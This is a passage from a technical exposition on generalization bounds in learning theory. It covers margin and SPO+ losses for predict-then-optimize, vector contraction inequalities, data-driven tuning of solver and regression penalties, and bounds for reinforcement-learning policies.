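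$$\frac{\|\hat c_1\|}\gamma\big(\ell(\hat c_1,c)-\ell(\hat c_2,c)\big)+\frac{\ell(\hat c_2,c)-\omega(c)}\gamma\big(\|\hat c_1\|-\|\hat c_2\|\big).$$

In the term with the two losses, the factor $\|\hat c_1\|$ cancels the same factor in the denominator of the slope, leaving $\|c\|/(\gamma\mu)$ per unit of change in the prediction. The other term contributes at most $\omega(c)/\gamma$. Applying the solver inequality to $c$ and $-c$ gives $\omega(c) \le 2\|c\|/\mu$, so the constant is at most $3\|c\|/(\gamma\mu)$. The slope is smaller outside the margin.

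The 2019 version of the paper has $5\|c\|/(\gamma\mu)$, because it bounds the two parts of the margin loss separately and so counts ω(c) twice. The calculation above follows the 2023 journal version.

### Contraction for vectors

We can now use contraction, but the prediction has d components instead of one. Suppose each cost $\varphi_i$ changes by at most L times the length of the change in its argument. The inequality in *A vector-contraction inequality for Rademacher complexities*, by Andreas Maurer, states that

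$$\mathbb E_\sigma\sup_f\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\,\varphi_i(f(x_i))\;\le\;\sqrt2\,L\;\mathbb E_\sigma\sup_f\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sum_{j=1}^d\sigma_{ij}\,f_j(x_i).$$

On the right, every component of every prediction has its own random sign. We call this expectation, without the factor $\sqrt2L$, the multivariate complexity.

The proof replaces one cost at a time, as for a single component. But the difference between two costs is now at most L times the length of a vector v, which is not a sum of the components of v. Khintchine's inequality supplies a sum:

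$$\|v\|\;\le\;\sqrt2\;\mathbb E\,\big|\sigma_1v_1+\dots+\sigma_dv_d\big|.$$

Exchanging the two rules then removes the absolute value, as before. No factor smaller than √2 works for random signs, because v = (1, 1) has length √2 and its signed sum is −2 or 2 with probability 1/4 each and 0 otherwise, which gives an average absolute value of 1. If standard normal variables replace the signs, the two sides are equal with a factor of $\sqrt{\pi/2}$, about 1.25.

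*Generalization Analysis for Contrastive Representation Learning* (2023) extends the inequality by allowing any convex, non-decreasing function to be applied to both suprema inside the expectations. With an exponential function, for example, the inequality bounds how often the supremum is unusually large.

For the margin loss, the result is that with probability at least 1 − δ, every model f in the class satisfies

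$$C(f)\;\le\;\hat C^\gamma(f)+\frac{6\sqrt2\,\rho_c}{\gamma\mu}\,R_n+\omega\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where C(f) is the expected SPO loss, $\hat C^\gamma(f)$ is the average margin loss on the sample, $\rho_c$ is the length of the longest cost vector and $R_n$ is now the multivariate complexity averaged over samples. (The 2019 constant would give 10 in place of 6.) We could also keep a separate constant for each observation inside the sum, as for the distributor's orders. For linear models, this replaces the longest cost vector with a root mean square.

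If the squares of all entries of B add up to at most W² and feature vectors have length at most 1, the multivariate complexity of linear models is at most $W\sqrt{d/n}$, which does not depend on the number of features p. If instead the absolute values of the entries add up to at most W and no feature exceeds 1 in absolute value, Massart's lemma gives $W\sqrt{2\ln(2dp)/n}$, which depends on d and p only through their logarithms. El Balghiti and colleagues give a similar bound with a slightly larger constant.

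### Choosing the margin

Suppose the taxi firm has 10,000 observations, true cost vectors of length 1 and W = √2. Its multivariate complexity is at most 0.02, and the complexity term in the bound is 0.17/γ, compared with a cost range of 2. A wide margin γ makes the complexity term small, but the sample loss then includes an extra penalty for every prediction shorter than γ.

The margin's effect on the bound depends on the lengths of the predictions. If they all have length at least 0.5, then γ = 0.5 adds nothing to the sample loss, and the complexity term is 0.34, or 0.034 for a million observations. If the lengths are instead spread evenly between 0 and 1, because on many days the features barely help predict where the next customer will be, the margin adds at most γ to the sample loss. The sum γ + 0.17/γ is smallest at γ = 0.41, where it is 0.82. For a million observations, the best margin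 is 0.13 and the sum is still 0.26, because it falls only as $n^{-1/4}$.

The firm cannot improve the bound by rescaling its model. Doubling all predictions changes no decisions and allows a margin twice as wide, but it also doubles W.

The bound above requires a margin fixed in advance, while the firm would like to try several on its data and keep the one with the smallest bound. El Balghiti and colleagues allow this with a grid of margins, each half as wide as the one before. They apply the bound to every margin in the grid and give the k-th a failure probability proportional to 1/k², so that the total stays below δ. Any other margin γ lies between some $\gamma_k$ in the grid and $2\gamma_k$. The margin loss never falls as the margin widens, so the sample loss at $\gamma_k$ is no larger than at γ, while $1/\gamma_k$ is at most 2/γ. For all margins up to a maximum $\bar\gamma$, the bound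 therefore holds with twice the complexity term, with ln(2/δ) in place of ln(1/δ), and with an additional term of

$$\omega\sqrt{\frac{\ln\log_2(2\bar\gamma/\gamma)}n}.$$

For the taxi firm with $\bar\gamma=\sqrt2$, this additional term is only 0.029 even at a margin of 0.01. Doubling the complexity term matters much more, but a finer grid of margins mostly avoids it. If each margin is the previous one divided by 1.1 instead of 2, the complexity term grows by only 10%, and the additional term rises to 0.040.

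### Margins for routes

The delivery firm's set of routes has corners, and the solver can be indifferent between two routes even if the prediction is far from zero. The 2019 paper left this case open. In the journal version, El Balghiti and colleagues replace the length of the prediction with its distance to the nearest tie, ν($\hat c$). This is the smallest change in $\hat c$ that gives the solver more than one optimal solution. For strongly convex sets, the only tie is at zero and the distance is $\|\hat c\|$. For a polyhedron with corners $v_1,\dots,v_K$,

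$$\nu(\hat c)=\min_{v_j\ne w^*(\hat c)}\frac{\hat c\cdot(v_j-w^*(\hat c))}{\|v_j-w^*(\hat c)\|}.$$

The numerator is route j's predicted cost minus the chosen route's, and the denominator is the square root of the number of roads that only one of the two routes uses. If routes A and B are each a single road, with predictions of 35 and 40 minutes, the distance is 5/√2 ≈ 3.5. Raising A's prediction by 2.5 minutes and lowering B's by the same amount produces the tie.

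A feasible set has what El Balghiti and colleagues call the strength property if, for some μ > 0, all predictions $\hat c$ and all w in the set,

$$\hat c\cdot(w-w^*(\hat c))\;\ge\;\frac{\mu\,\nu(\hat c)}2\,\|w-w^*(\hat c)\|^2.$$

This is the inequality for strongly convex sets with $\|\hat c\|$ replaced by ν($\hat c$), and the rest of the argument holds with the same replacement. The Lipschitz constant of the margin loss becomes $(\|c\|/\mu+\omega(c))/\gamma$.

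Polyhedra have the property with μ = 2/Δ, where Δ is the largest distance between two corners. By the formula for ν, the predicted cost of each corner $v_j$ exceeds that of $w^*$ by at least $\nu(\hat c)\|v_j-w^*\|$. Any w in the set is a weighted average of corners, so its predicted cost exceeds that of $w^*$ by at least $\nu(\hat c)\|w-w^*\|$. Since $\|w-w^*\|$ is at most Δ, the excess is also at least $\nu(\hat c)\|w-w^*\|^2/\Delta$.

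A direct argument gives a smaller Lipschitz constant for polyhedra. The solver's route stays the same until the prediction reaches a tie, where the margin loss is ω(c) whichever route the solver returns. Between ties only ν changes, so the margin loss has a slope of at most ω(c)/γ. In the 5-by-5 grid, suppose each road takes between 1 and 3 minutes. All routes use eight roads, so ω(c) is at most 16 minutes. Because the routes use the same number of roads, we can also measure times as deviations from 2 minutes without affecting any choice. The strength property then gives a constant of about 29/γ, and the direct argument gives 16/γ.

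The table compares the two methods for a million trips. It shows twice the Rademacher complexity divided by the 16-minute range. For the margin bound, feature vectors and the weight vector for each road have length at most 1.

| Method, for a million trips | 5 features | 500 features |
|---|---|---|
| Routes counted, 40 roads | 0.19 | 1.9 |
| Routes counted, 16 blocks, centred | 0.06 | 0.60 |
| Margin of half a minute, 16 blocks | 0.14 | 0.14 |

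The counting bound is smaller with few features, and the margin bound is smaller with many. The margin bound also includes an extra penalty on the sample, which the table leaves out. To avoid any penalty at γ = 0.5, the chosen route must be predicted to take at least one minute less than a route that differs only in going round a single block the other way, and at least two minutes less than a route that shares no roads with it.

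Computing the margin loss from the formula for ν requires listing every corner. A 5-by-5 grid has 70 corners, a 10-by-10 grid has 48,620, and a 20-by-20 grid has 35 billion.

### A convex substitute

For training, Elmachtoub and Grigas proposed a convex replacement called the SPO+ loss:

$$\ell_+(\hat c,c)=\max_{w\in S}\,(c-2\hat c)\cdot w+2\hat c\cdot w^*(c)-c\cdot w^*(c).$$

The SPO+ loss is never below the SPO loss. Setting $w=w^*(\hat c)$ in the maximum that defines it gives the lower bound $\ell(\hat c,c)+2\hat c\cdot(w^*(c)-w^*(\hat c))$. The added term cannot be negative because $w^*(\hat c)$ has the lowest predicted cost.

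In the example where route A takes 30 minutes and route B takes 40, let m be the number of minutes by which the model predicts A to be faster. The SPO+ loss is then max(0, 10 − 2m). It is 10 when the predicted times are equal and zero once m reaches 5. If the model wrongly predicts that B is 20 minutes faster, the SPO+ loss is 50, although the van loses only 10 minutes.

The slope of the SPO+ loss is twice the difference between two points of S, so its Lipschitz constant is at most 2Δ whatever the true costs are, and no margin is needed. In the grid, Δ = 4 and the constant is 8, the same as for the margin loss with a margin of two minutes. For a million trips, the complexity term is 0.57 minutes, or 0.036 of the range. But the bound adds this to the average SPO+ loss on the sample, which can be large even for a good model.

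A model with low SPO+ loss does not always choose good routes. Suppose B is 5 minutes faster than A on 80% of days, but 40 minutes slower on the other 20%, when a bridge opens, and no feature predicts which days those are. A is 4 minutes faster on average. If m is B's predicted time minus A's, the expected SPO+ loss is 0.2 max(0, 40 − 2m) + 0.8 max(0, 5 + 2m), which is smallest at m = −2.5. The firm would therefore choose B and lose an average of 8 minutes a day relative to that day's faster route, compared with 4 minutes for A. Least squares would predict the average difference and choose A.

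Liu and Grigas (2021), in *Risk Bounds and Calibration for a Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method*, restate conditions under which the expected costs are the prediction with the lowest expected SPO+ loss. For given features, the distribution of costs must be continuous and symmetric around its mean, and exactly one decision must be best for the mean costs.

Liu and Grigas also show how close to its minimum the SPO+ loss must be to keep the regret below ε. The excess over the minimum has to be of order ε² if S is a polyhedron, but only of order ε if S is a level set of a smooth and strongly convex function. These results require further mild assumptions on the distribution. Regret here is relative to the best possible prediction, so the class has to contain that prediction. Since the excess SPO+ loss falls as $1/\sqrt n$, the guaranteed regret falls as $n^{-1/4}$ for polyhedra and as $n^{-1/2}$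 for the level sets. Halving the guaranteed regret therefore takes 16 times as much data for polyhedra and four times as much for the level sets.

### Other norms and other solvers

Maurer's inequality measures changes in the prediction by their Euclidean length. Some losses, such as the predicted time of the slowest of K deliveries, change by no more than the largest change in any component. For these losses, *$\ell_{\infty}$ Vector Contraction for Rademacher Complexity* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2019) bounds the complexity by about √K times the largest complexity of any single component, up to logarithmic factors. If each of 100 deliveries has a separate model with complexity 0.001, the multivariate complexity is 100 × 0.001 = 0.1, and Maurer's inequality gives 0.14. Foster and Rakhlin's bound gives 0.01 before constants and logarithmic factors. This advantage disappears if the models share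 one limit W on all their weights together, because the multivariate complexity is then also of order √K.

For p-norms with p between 1 and 2, *A vector-contraction inequality for Rademacher complexities using $p$-stable variables* (Zatarain-Vera, 2019) replaces the random signs with p-stable random variables. A sum of such variables with weights v has the same distribution as one of them multiplied by the p-norm of v, so the sum's average size is proportional to that norm. Normal variables have the same property for Euclidean length. The journal version of El Balghiti and colleagues' paper suggests that this approach could help with some polyhedra.

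All the losses so far are linear in the decision. In many planning problems, the true objective is too complicated to be linear, so operations researchers train a model to supply the inputs of a simpler problem that a solver can handle. Aubin-Frankowski, De Castro and colleagues (2024) study such policies in *Generalization Bounds of Surrogate Policies for Combinatorial Optimization Problems*. The losses of these policies, like the SPO loss, can jump when the solver switches from one solution to another.

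Adding random noise to the predictions smooths such jumps without requiring a margin or a list of corners. If the noise in each component is normal with standard deviation s, the expected loss has a Lipschitz constant of at most $\omega/(s\sqrt{2\pi})$, or 0.40ω/s, for any set of decisions and any loss between 0 and ω, so vector contraction applies. If s = 2 minutes and route A is predicted to be 5 minutes faster than route B, the van still takes B about 4% of the time. The firm can estimate the smoothed loss by running the solver repeatedly, but the guarantee covers only vans that it also routes with noise.

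## Tuning an algorithm's settings across many tasks

The delivery firm uses a solver to choose routes, and the solver has settings. It may plan a day's routes in ten seconds under one setting and in an hour under another. The firm can rerun its past planning problems under different settings and keep the setting with the lowest average time. The decision is now a setting, and each observation is a whole problem, which we call a task. A sample of T tasks replaces the n observations in the earlier formulas.

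Data-driven algorithm design means tuning an algorithm's settings across many tasks. Rishi Gupta and Tim Roughgarden started it in 2016, and others have since applied it to clustering, integer programming and regression. *Generalization Guarantees on Data-Driven Tuning of Gradient Descent with Langevin Updates* (2026) extends it to an optimiser that adds random noise to every step. The right bound depends on how performance on a task changes with the setting. For solvers, performance is constant over regions of settings and jumps at their borders. For regression penalties, it usually changes gradually, at a rate that depends on the task's data.

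### Solver settings: counting regions

Many planning problems are integer programmes, which have a linear objective, linear constraints and some variables that must be whole numbers. A branch-and-cut solver first solves the problem without the whole-number requirement. If the answer is to send 2.4 vans, the solver can branch, which means solving one problem with at most 2 vans and another with at least 3. It can also add a cut, a constraint that rules out the fractional answer but no whole-number one. Branching produces a tree of problems, and the tree's size measures how much work the solver does.

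At each step, the solver scores its options and takes the best. According to *Generalization Guarantees for Learning Branch-and-Cut Policies in Integer Programming*, by Hongyu Cheng and Amitabh Basu, the solver SCIP can score a cut by a weighted sum of four measures, such as how far the current answer violates the cut. The four weights are the settings to tune.

Suppose the solver scores cuts by only two measures, with weights w and 1 − w. One cut has values 0.5 and 0.2, and another has 0.3 and 0.6. Their scores are 0.2 + 0.3w and 0.6 − 0.3w, so the solver takes the first cut if w is above 2/3 and the second if it is below. Moving w from 0.66 to 0.67 can change the whole search and shrink the tree from 900 nodes to 40, while moving it from 0.67 to 0.68 may change nothing. Tree size is therefore not Lipschitz in w, so contraction does not help. Trying a fixed grid of weights would allow a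 union bound, but Balcan, Dick, Sandholm and Vitercik showed that the best setting on a grid can be much worse than the best setting overall.

The weights affect a comparison between two options only through the sign of the difference between their scores, which is linear in the weights. If two weight vectors give the same signs for every comparison that could arise on the T tasks, the solver makes the same choices under both and builds the same trees. The number N of different cost vectors is therefore at most the number of sign patterns. For q comparisons and k weights, with q ≥ k,

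$$N\;\le\;2\Big(\frac{2eq}k\Big)^k,\qquad\text{and so}\qquad \hat R_T\;\le\;B\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{2T}}$$

by Massart's lemma, where B is the largest possible cost and we have subtracted B/2 from every entry. Cheng and Basu have a bound twice as large because they subtract the average vector but do not use the reduction in length.

Solvers often add cuts only at the start of the search. Suppose a solver does this for three rounds, choosing one of 50 cuts each time. It can reach at most 1 + 50 + 2,500 = 2,551 states. Each state has 1,225 pairs of cuts to compare, so there are at most 3.1 million comparisons per task. For four weights and 1,000 tasks, twice the complexity is 0.42B.

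### When a count on the sample helps

The count in this example holds for every possible task, but it becomes useless if the weights guide the whole search. With 50 options at each of up to 10,000 decisions, the number of conceivable states is about $50^{9{,}999}$, and twice the complexity is 17.7B. Bringing it below B would take more than 300,000 tasks. The worst-case pseudo-dimension has the same weakness, since Cheng and Basu's bound on it is proportional to the number of weights, the maximum number of rounds and the logarithm of the number of options.

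Most searches end long before they reach this limit. If no choice of weights leads the solver to more than 20,000 states on any of the 1,000 past tasks, the bound on twice the complexity falls to 0.44B. A rough count is enough because the bound depends on its logarithm, and a count a hundred times larger raises the bound only to 0.48B.

However, the count must include every state the solver could reach under some choice of weights, not just those logged in a single run. Cheng and Basu define their count using the states the solver meets when it runs on a task, but their proof needs all the reachable ones. With one free weight, the firm can find all the regions exactly. It runs the solver at w = 0 and works out the smallest w at which any comparison made during the run would change sign. The run stays the same up to that point, so the firm restarts just beyond it. If this gives 200 regions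 for each of 1,000 tasks, there are at most 199,001 cost vectors, and twice the complexity is 0.16B.

Cheng and Basu illustrate the advantage with problems whose variables must each be 0 or 1, and in which fixing any one variable leaves no solution. The search ends at once whichever variable the solver branches on, so each task has only one state in which to choose a variable. The worst-case bound still grows with the maximum number of rounds. But the tree has three nodes under any weights, so the exact complexity of tree size is zero, and even the bound based on the sample count is higher than necessary.

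The factor B can also make the bound too loose to be useful. If the solver stops at 10,000 nodes, 0.44B is 4,400 nodes, while trees usually have only a few hundred. Massart's lemma needs only the lengths of the cost vectors, so if the root mean square tree size on the sample is at most 500 for every choice of weights, twice the complexity is at most 442 nodes. McDiarmid's deviation term still contains the limit of 10,000.

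Worst-case bounds can use the solver's structure too. When a score depends only on the path from the root of the tree to the current node, a bound by Balcan, Prasad, Sandholm and Vitercik depends on the tree's depth instead of its total size. Such improvements have a limit. *How hard is learning to cut?* (Khalife and Lodi, 2025) shows that, for a wide family of cut-selection rules, learning to minimise tree size takes at least as many samples, up to a constant, as learning an arbitrary target function with the same rules under squared loss.

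### Ridge penalties: contraction through another function

Now suppose a retail chain forecasts demand separately for each of its 500 shops, using 1,000 features. It wants one penalty that will also work for new shops. Each shop is a task with its own training and validation data. Write the n training inputs as the columns of a matrix X and the outputs as a vector y. Ridge regression minimises the squared error plus λ times the squared length of the weights, which gives

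$$\hat w_\lambda=(XX^{\mathsf T}+\lambda I)^{-1}Xy.$$

The loss of λ on a task is the average loss of these weights on the validation examples. Using the same λ for every shop makes sense if the shops resemble one another. For example, if the true weights are normally distributed around zero with variance ω² per feature, and the noise is normal with variance s², the best penalty is s²/ω².

With a single feature, XXᵀ is the sum v of its squares. If the true weight is 1 and there is no noise, the fitted weight is v/(v + λ). Raising the penalty λ from 0 to 0.1 lowers the fitted weight from 1 to 0.999 if v = 100, but to 0.09 if v = 0.01, so a task whose feature hardly varies is far more sensitive to the penalty.

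With many features, the smallest non-zero singular value V of XXᵀ has the role of v. The penalty multiplies each direction in the data by 1/(e + λ), where e is the singular value for that direction, and this factor changes fastest when e is smallest. Directions with e = 0 do not matter, because Xy has no component in them. For a validation input x, the prediction therefore changes by at most

$$\big|x\cdot\hat w_\lambda-x\cdot\hat w_{\lambda'}\big|\;\le\;\|x\|\,\|Xy\|\,\Big|\frac1{V+\lambda}-\frac1{V+\lambda'}\Big|.$$

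This is the main idea of *Distribution-dependent Generalization Bounds for Tuning Linear Regression Across Tasks*, by Maria-Florina Balcan, Saumya Goyal and Dravyansh Sharma. They call the property "Lipschitzness in another function", and here that function is 1/(V + λ). As with the distributor's pallets, we can apply contraction to this function instead of the decision itself. This helps because 1/(V + λ) stays between 0 and 1/V however large λ gets.

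But V differs between tasks, and the function has to be the same for all of them. Lowering V makes 1/(V + λ) steeper, so we can use the smallest value in the sample, $V_{\min}$. Let L be the Lipschitz constant of the loss in the prediction, and let $c_t$ be L times $\|X_ty_t\|$ times the average length of the validation inputs of task t. As with a single price for all customers, the common function comes out of the signed average:

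$$\hat R_T\;\le\;\mathbb E_\sigma\sup_{\lambda\ge0}\frac1{V_{\min}+\lambda}\cdot\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T\sigma_tc_t\;\le\;\frac1{2V_{\min}\sqrt T}\sqrt{\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^Tc_t^2}.$$

The supremum is attained at λ = 0 if the signed average is positive, and is zero, approached as λ grows, if the average is negative. This explains the factor of ½, which Balcan and colleagues lose by taking an absolute value. Their proof also contracts to the sum of a task's predictions before it uses 1/(V + λ). That step can fail because changes in two predictions may cancel in the sum while both losses rise. Contracting directly, with one constant per task, avoids the problem.

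### Finite tasks and finite validation data

Balcan and colleagues split the gap into two parts before they apply contraction. Between the true cost and the sample cost they place a third quantity, which uses the validation inputs and noise in the sample but averages over all possible training data and true functions. The difference between this quantity and the sample cost comes from having finitely many tasks. It needs one random sign per task and leads to the complexity above. The difference between the true cost and this quantity comes from having finitely many validation examples. With $n_v$ of them per task, all $n_vT$ examples get their own signs. Since a larger penalty can only shorten the weights, this part has complexity of at most

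$$\frac L{\sqrt{n_vT}}\,\sqrt{\mathbb E\|x\|^2}\;\mathbb E\,\frac{\|y\|}{\sqrt V}.$$

The order of the two steps matters because averaging over the validation data first, as earlier work on learning from many tasks did, leaves an error of order $1/\sqrt{n_v}$ that more tasks do not reduce. With $n_v = 100$ validation examples per task and $T = 500$ tasks, $1/\sqrt{n_v}$ is 0.1 and $1/\sqrt{n_vT}$ is 0.0045.

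For ridge regression, though, we don't need the split. The tasks are independent observations, so we can apply symmetrisation to the entire gap with one random sign per task. The expected gap is then at most twice the complexity bound obtained by contraction. This argument doesn't require the examples within a task to be independent.

### The cost of the maximum over tasks

Averaging the bound over samples produces the expected maximum of $1/V_t$ over the tasks, and one badly conditioned task can dominate it. To bound this maximum, note that its q-th power is at most the sum of the q-th powers, so

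$$\mathbb E\max_{t\le T}\frac1{V_t}\;\le\;T^{1/q}\Big(\mathbb E\,V^{-q}\Big)^{1/q}.$$

Balcan and colleagues assume independent features with bounded density, variance of order 1/d and at least 6d training examples per task. This allows q = d/2, and the expected maximum is then of order $(d/n)\,T^{2/d}$. With 500 tasks, the factor $T^{2/d}$ is 1.01 for 1,000 features and 3.5 for ten. For four features it is √500, which cancels the benefit of having more tasks. More training data reduces the factor, because q can be as large as n/12 with n training examples per task. For ten features and 600 training examples, the factor is 1.13.

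Separate constants also reduce how much the maximum over tasks loosens the bound. For any $v > 0$, the function $1/(V_t+\lambda)$ changes with $\lambda$ at most $\max(1,v/V_t)^2$ times as fast as $1/(v+\lambda)$. We can therefore use $1/(v+\lambda)$ for every task and multiply $c_t$ by this factor. Suppose $V_t = 1$ for 499 tasks and $V_t = 0.01$ for one, and the tasks are otherwise alike. The maximum puts a factor of 100 into the bound, while separate constants with $v = 0.05$ give a factor of 30.

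### The rates and what they leave out

The table shows the rates, without constants, that Balcan and colleagues state or derive from earlier work. The rates are for 1,000 features, 500 tasks, 6,000 training examples per task and 95% confidence.

| Setting and assumptions | Rate | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Elastic net, any distribution | $\sqrt{(d+\ln(1/\delta))/T}$ | 1.42 |
| Ridge, any distribution | $\sqrt{(\ln d+\ln(1/\delta))/T}$ | 0.14 |
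| Ridge, independent features | $\big(T^{2/d}+\sqrt{\ln(T/\delta)}\big)/\sqrt T$ | 0.18 |
| Elastic net, independent features with light tails | $1/\sqrt{nT}+\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/T}$ | 0.08 |

The elastic net combines the ridge penalty with the lasso penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the absolute weights. Its worst-case rate of about $\sqrt{d/T}$ cannot be improved without assumptions on the data, because its pseudo-dimension is of order $d$.

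The ridge rate for independent features treats $\|Xy\|$ as a constant, although $Xy$ is a sum over $n$ training examples. In a well-conditioned task without noise, $\|Xy\|$ grows like $n/d$ and $1/V$ falls like $d/n$, so $\|Xy\|/V$ stays close to the norm of the weights. Noise adds a term of order $d/\sqrt n$ times the noise's standard deviation. The bound therefore does not depend on $d$ only if there is enough training data or the noise is small.

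The worst-case bound for ridge is easy to derive with explicit constants. The validation loss under squared error is a ratio of polynomials in λ of degree at most 2d, so it crosses any given level at most 2d times. On T tasks, the answers to "is the loss at least r?" therefore form at most 2dT + 1 patterns as λ varies. A loss between 0 and B is the integral of these answers over r from 0 to B, so its complexity is at most B times the largest complexity of the patterns, which gives

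$$\hat R_T\;\le\;B\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2dT+1)}{2T}}.$$

For the retail chain, the worst-case bound is 0.12B. To compare it with the contraction bound, suppose that no validation error exceeds 1, so that B = 1 and L = 2, that the feature vectors and true weights have length 1, and that the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. With 6,000 training examples per shop, random matrix theory gives V ≈ 2.1 and $\|Xy\|$ ≈ 10, and the contraction bound is 0.21. With 100,000 examples per shop, it falls to 0.06. The contraction bound, which uses the conditioning of the data, is therefore better than the worst-case bound only when shops have many more than 6,000 training examples.

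The contraction bound also improves if the shops' true weights lie close to a known vector μ. Balcan and colleagues penalise the distance from μ instead of the distance from zero. The bound then depends on the true weights' distance from μ rather than their length, but it gains a term for the error in estimating μ.

### Lasso, elastic net and best subsets

As λ changes, the lasso keeps the same features in use, with the same signs s, until some weight reaches zero or a new feature enters. Within each such piece the weights are linear in λ:

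$$\hat w=(XX^{\mathsf T})^{-1}\big(Xy-\tfrac12\lambda s\big),$$

where X now contains only the features in use. They move at a speed of at most $\sqrt d/(2V)$. Because the weights are continuous in λ, the steepest piece limits the change over the whole range, and contraction works through λ itself. This requires an upper limit on λ. Balcan and colleagues take the maximum of 1/V over all subsets of features as well as all tasks. If XXᵀ is invertible, removing features never lowers its smallest singular value, so the maximum over subsets costs nothing.

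Their rate for the elastic net needs two corrections. First, the proof applies a result for features of variance 1 to features of variance 1/d, so V should be of order n/d, not n. With the lasso penalty capped at 1, the leading term becomes $d^{3/2}/(n\sqrt T)$, or 0.24 in the example. Second, the proof ignores the effect of changing the ridge penalty. The leading term nearly vanishes when the lasso penalty is nearly zero throughout, but tuning the ridge penalty alone still has positive complexity, so a complete bound needs another term like the one for ridge.

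For the lasso alone, the chain can also get a bound by tracing the exact path of the weights for each shop in the sample and counting its pieces. Under squared error, the validation loss is quadratic in each piece, so it crosses any level at most twice. With 3,000 pieces per shop, there are at most 3 million patterns, and the complexity is at most 0.12B. Without the count, there can be up to about $3^d$ pieces, since each weight is positive, negative or zero, and the argument used for ridge then gives a useless bound of 1.05B. The bound from the sample count requires independent shops and a bounded loss, but no assumption about the features.

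Best subset selection adds a penalty λ for each feature used, and its cost is piecewise constant in λ, like a solver's. There are at most d + 1 pieces, because only the subset with the smallest training error can be selected among those of the same size, and the selected size can only fall as λ rises. Balcan and colleagues use the looser bound of $2^d$ pieces, the number of subsets, and obtain a pseudo-dimension of order d. With 500 shops and 1,000 features, the d + 1 bound gives at most 500,001 cost vectors and a complexity of at most 0.11B.

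### Where worst-case bounds are still needed

The distribution-dependent rates assume that tasks are independent draws from one distribution, and that the examples within each task are too. The loss must be bounded and Lipschitz, the true relationship linear, and the features independent of one another with a bounded density or light tails. For the elastic net, the ridge penalty must also stay above a positive minimum. Both rates require more training examples than features, at least six times as many for ridge, so they don't cover many of the problems for which people use penalties. The worst-case bounds assume only that the tasks are independent and the loss is bounded.

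This makes the worst-case bounds suitable for cross-validation on a single data set, where each random split into training and validation data counts as a task. The splits are independent once the data are fixed, but the examples within a split are not, because each can appear only once. For ridge regression, on the order of $\ln d/\varepsilon^2$ splits are enough to choose a penalty whose average performance over all splits is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. The guarantee does not extend to new data.

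*Provably Data-driven Multiple Hyper-parameter Tuning with Structured Loss Function* (2026) extended the worst-case theory to tuning several settings at once when each evaluation involves fitting a model. For the same problem, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Tight Bounds for Data-driven Multiple Hyper-parameter Tuning with Structured Loss Function*, then proved smaller upper bounds on the pseudo-dimension for training objectives made of polynomial pieces. They eliminate the model's parameters and count the connected regions of settings on which the polynomials' possible signs stay the same. Their lower bounds match or nearly match the upper bounds' dependence on the number of pieces, the number of boundaries and the degree of the polynomials. For the weighted group lasso, which has a separate penalty for each group of features, the new bound on the number of tasks is smaller by a factor equal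 to the number of penalties.

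## Neural-network policies

In the last section, each shop counted as one independent observation, although the data within a shop could be related. The same distinction applies to policies that act over many steps. Suppose the distributor uses a neural network to choose each morning's order for an item, based on current stock, recent sales and the season. Monday's order affects Tuesday's stock and therefore Tuesday's order, so the days are dependent. But if the distributor has recorded a 20-day run for each of 1,000 unrelated items, the runs are independent. We call each run an episode.

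Symmetrisation can swap whole episodes but not single days. The earlier bounds therefore apply if $Z_i$ is an episode, $c(\pi,Z_i)$ is the policy's total cost in it and n is the number of episodes. With daily costs between 0 and 1 and δ = 0.05, McDiarmid's deviation term is 0.77 per episode, or 0.039 a day. Treating the 20,000 days as independent would give 0.0087 a day, which is 4.5 times smaller but unjustified.

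The distributor also has to know what a new policy would have cost in a past episode. If demand does not depend on its orders, it can replay the recorded demand under any policy. If customers who find an item out of stock go elsewhere, it has to weight the records, as the hospital did, and the weight of an episode is the product of the daily weights. If the old policy picked one of two quantities at random each day, an episode that matches the new policy on all 20 days has a weight of $2^{20}$, about a million, and the chance that any of the 1,000 episodes matches is about 0.1%.

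### Bounds for whole episodes

van der Knaap, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, bound the gap over independent episodes for networks that control simulated walking robots. They train a policy to respond to a mirrored state with the mirrored action. Averaging each policy with its mirror image never increases the distance between two policies, so the symmetric policies have a covering number no larger than that of the whole class. The covering number then goes into Dudley's integral. They print the remainder of the integral as $8r/\sqrt n$, where r is the smallest distance in the chain. This cannot be right, because r may be almost as large as the range of returns. The integral then vanishes, and every class would have a gap of order $1/\sqrt n$, however rich it is. The term should be 8r.

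Their argument also requires the return to be Lipschitz in the policy, and the Lipschitz constant can be very large over many steps. If a disturbance grows by 10% per step, an error in the first action is 117 times as large after 50 steps.

Episodes collected during training raise another difficulty, since each one changes the policy that produces the next. Qian, Storkey and He (2026), in *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, nevertheless assume that they are independent. For H steps, A possible actions and rewards between 0 and 1, they bound the part of the gap that does not come from a change of environment by

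$$LH\sqrt{2\ln A}+2\sum_{h=1}^H\hat R_h+3H^2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4H/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Here $\hat R_h$ is the complexity of the value functions at step h, and L bounds how much changing the policy can change the expected value of the states it visits. The term with L accounts for changes in the policy during training and does not shrink with more episodes. It is also larger than necessary, because it uses a bound of $\sqrt{2\ln A}$ on the total variation distance between policies. This bound is 1.2 for two actions and 1.9 for six, but the distance never exceeds 1.

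Qian and colleagues trained a network in two small games in which 10% of its actions were replaced at random, and tested it without this interference. A penalty on the squared weights reduced the average gap from 35 to 15 in a taxi game and from 207 to 150 in a cliff-walking game. These reductions fit the theory, but the results are noisy. Each average comes from five runs, the standard deviation for the unpenalised taxi network was 23, and two of the five penalty strengths made almost no difference in cliff walking.

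### Learning from single steps

Batch reinforcement learning makes use of individual steps by learning a value function. Let $f_h(s,a)$ be a prediction of the total cost from step h onwards if the policy takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards. The correct predictions satisfy the Bellman equation

$$f_h(s,a)=c_h(s,a)+\mathbb E\,\min_{a'}f_{h+1}(s',a'),$$

where s′ is the next state. The policy takes the action with the lowest prediction. The Bellman error is the mean squared difference between the two sides, averaged over the H steps.

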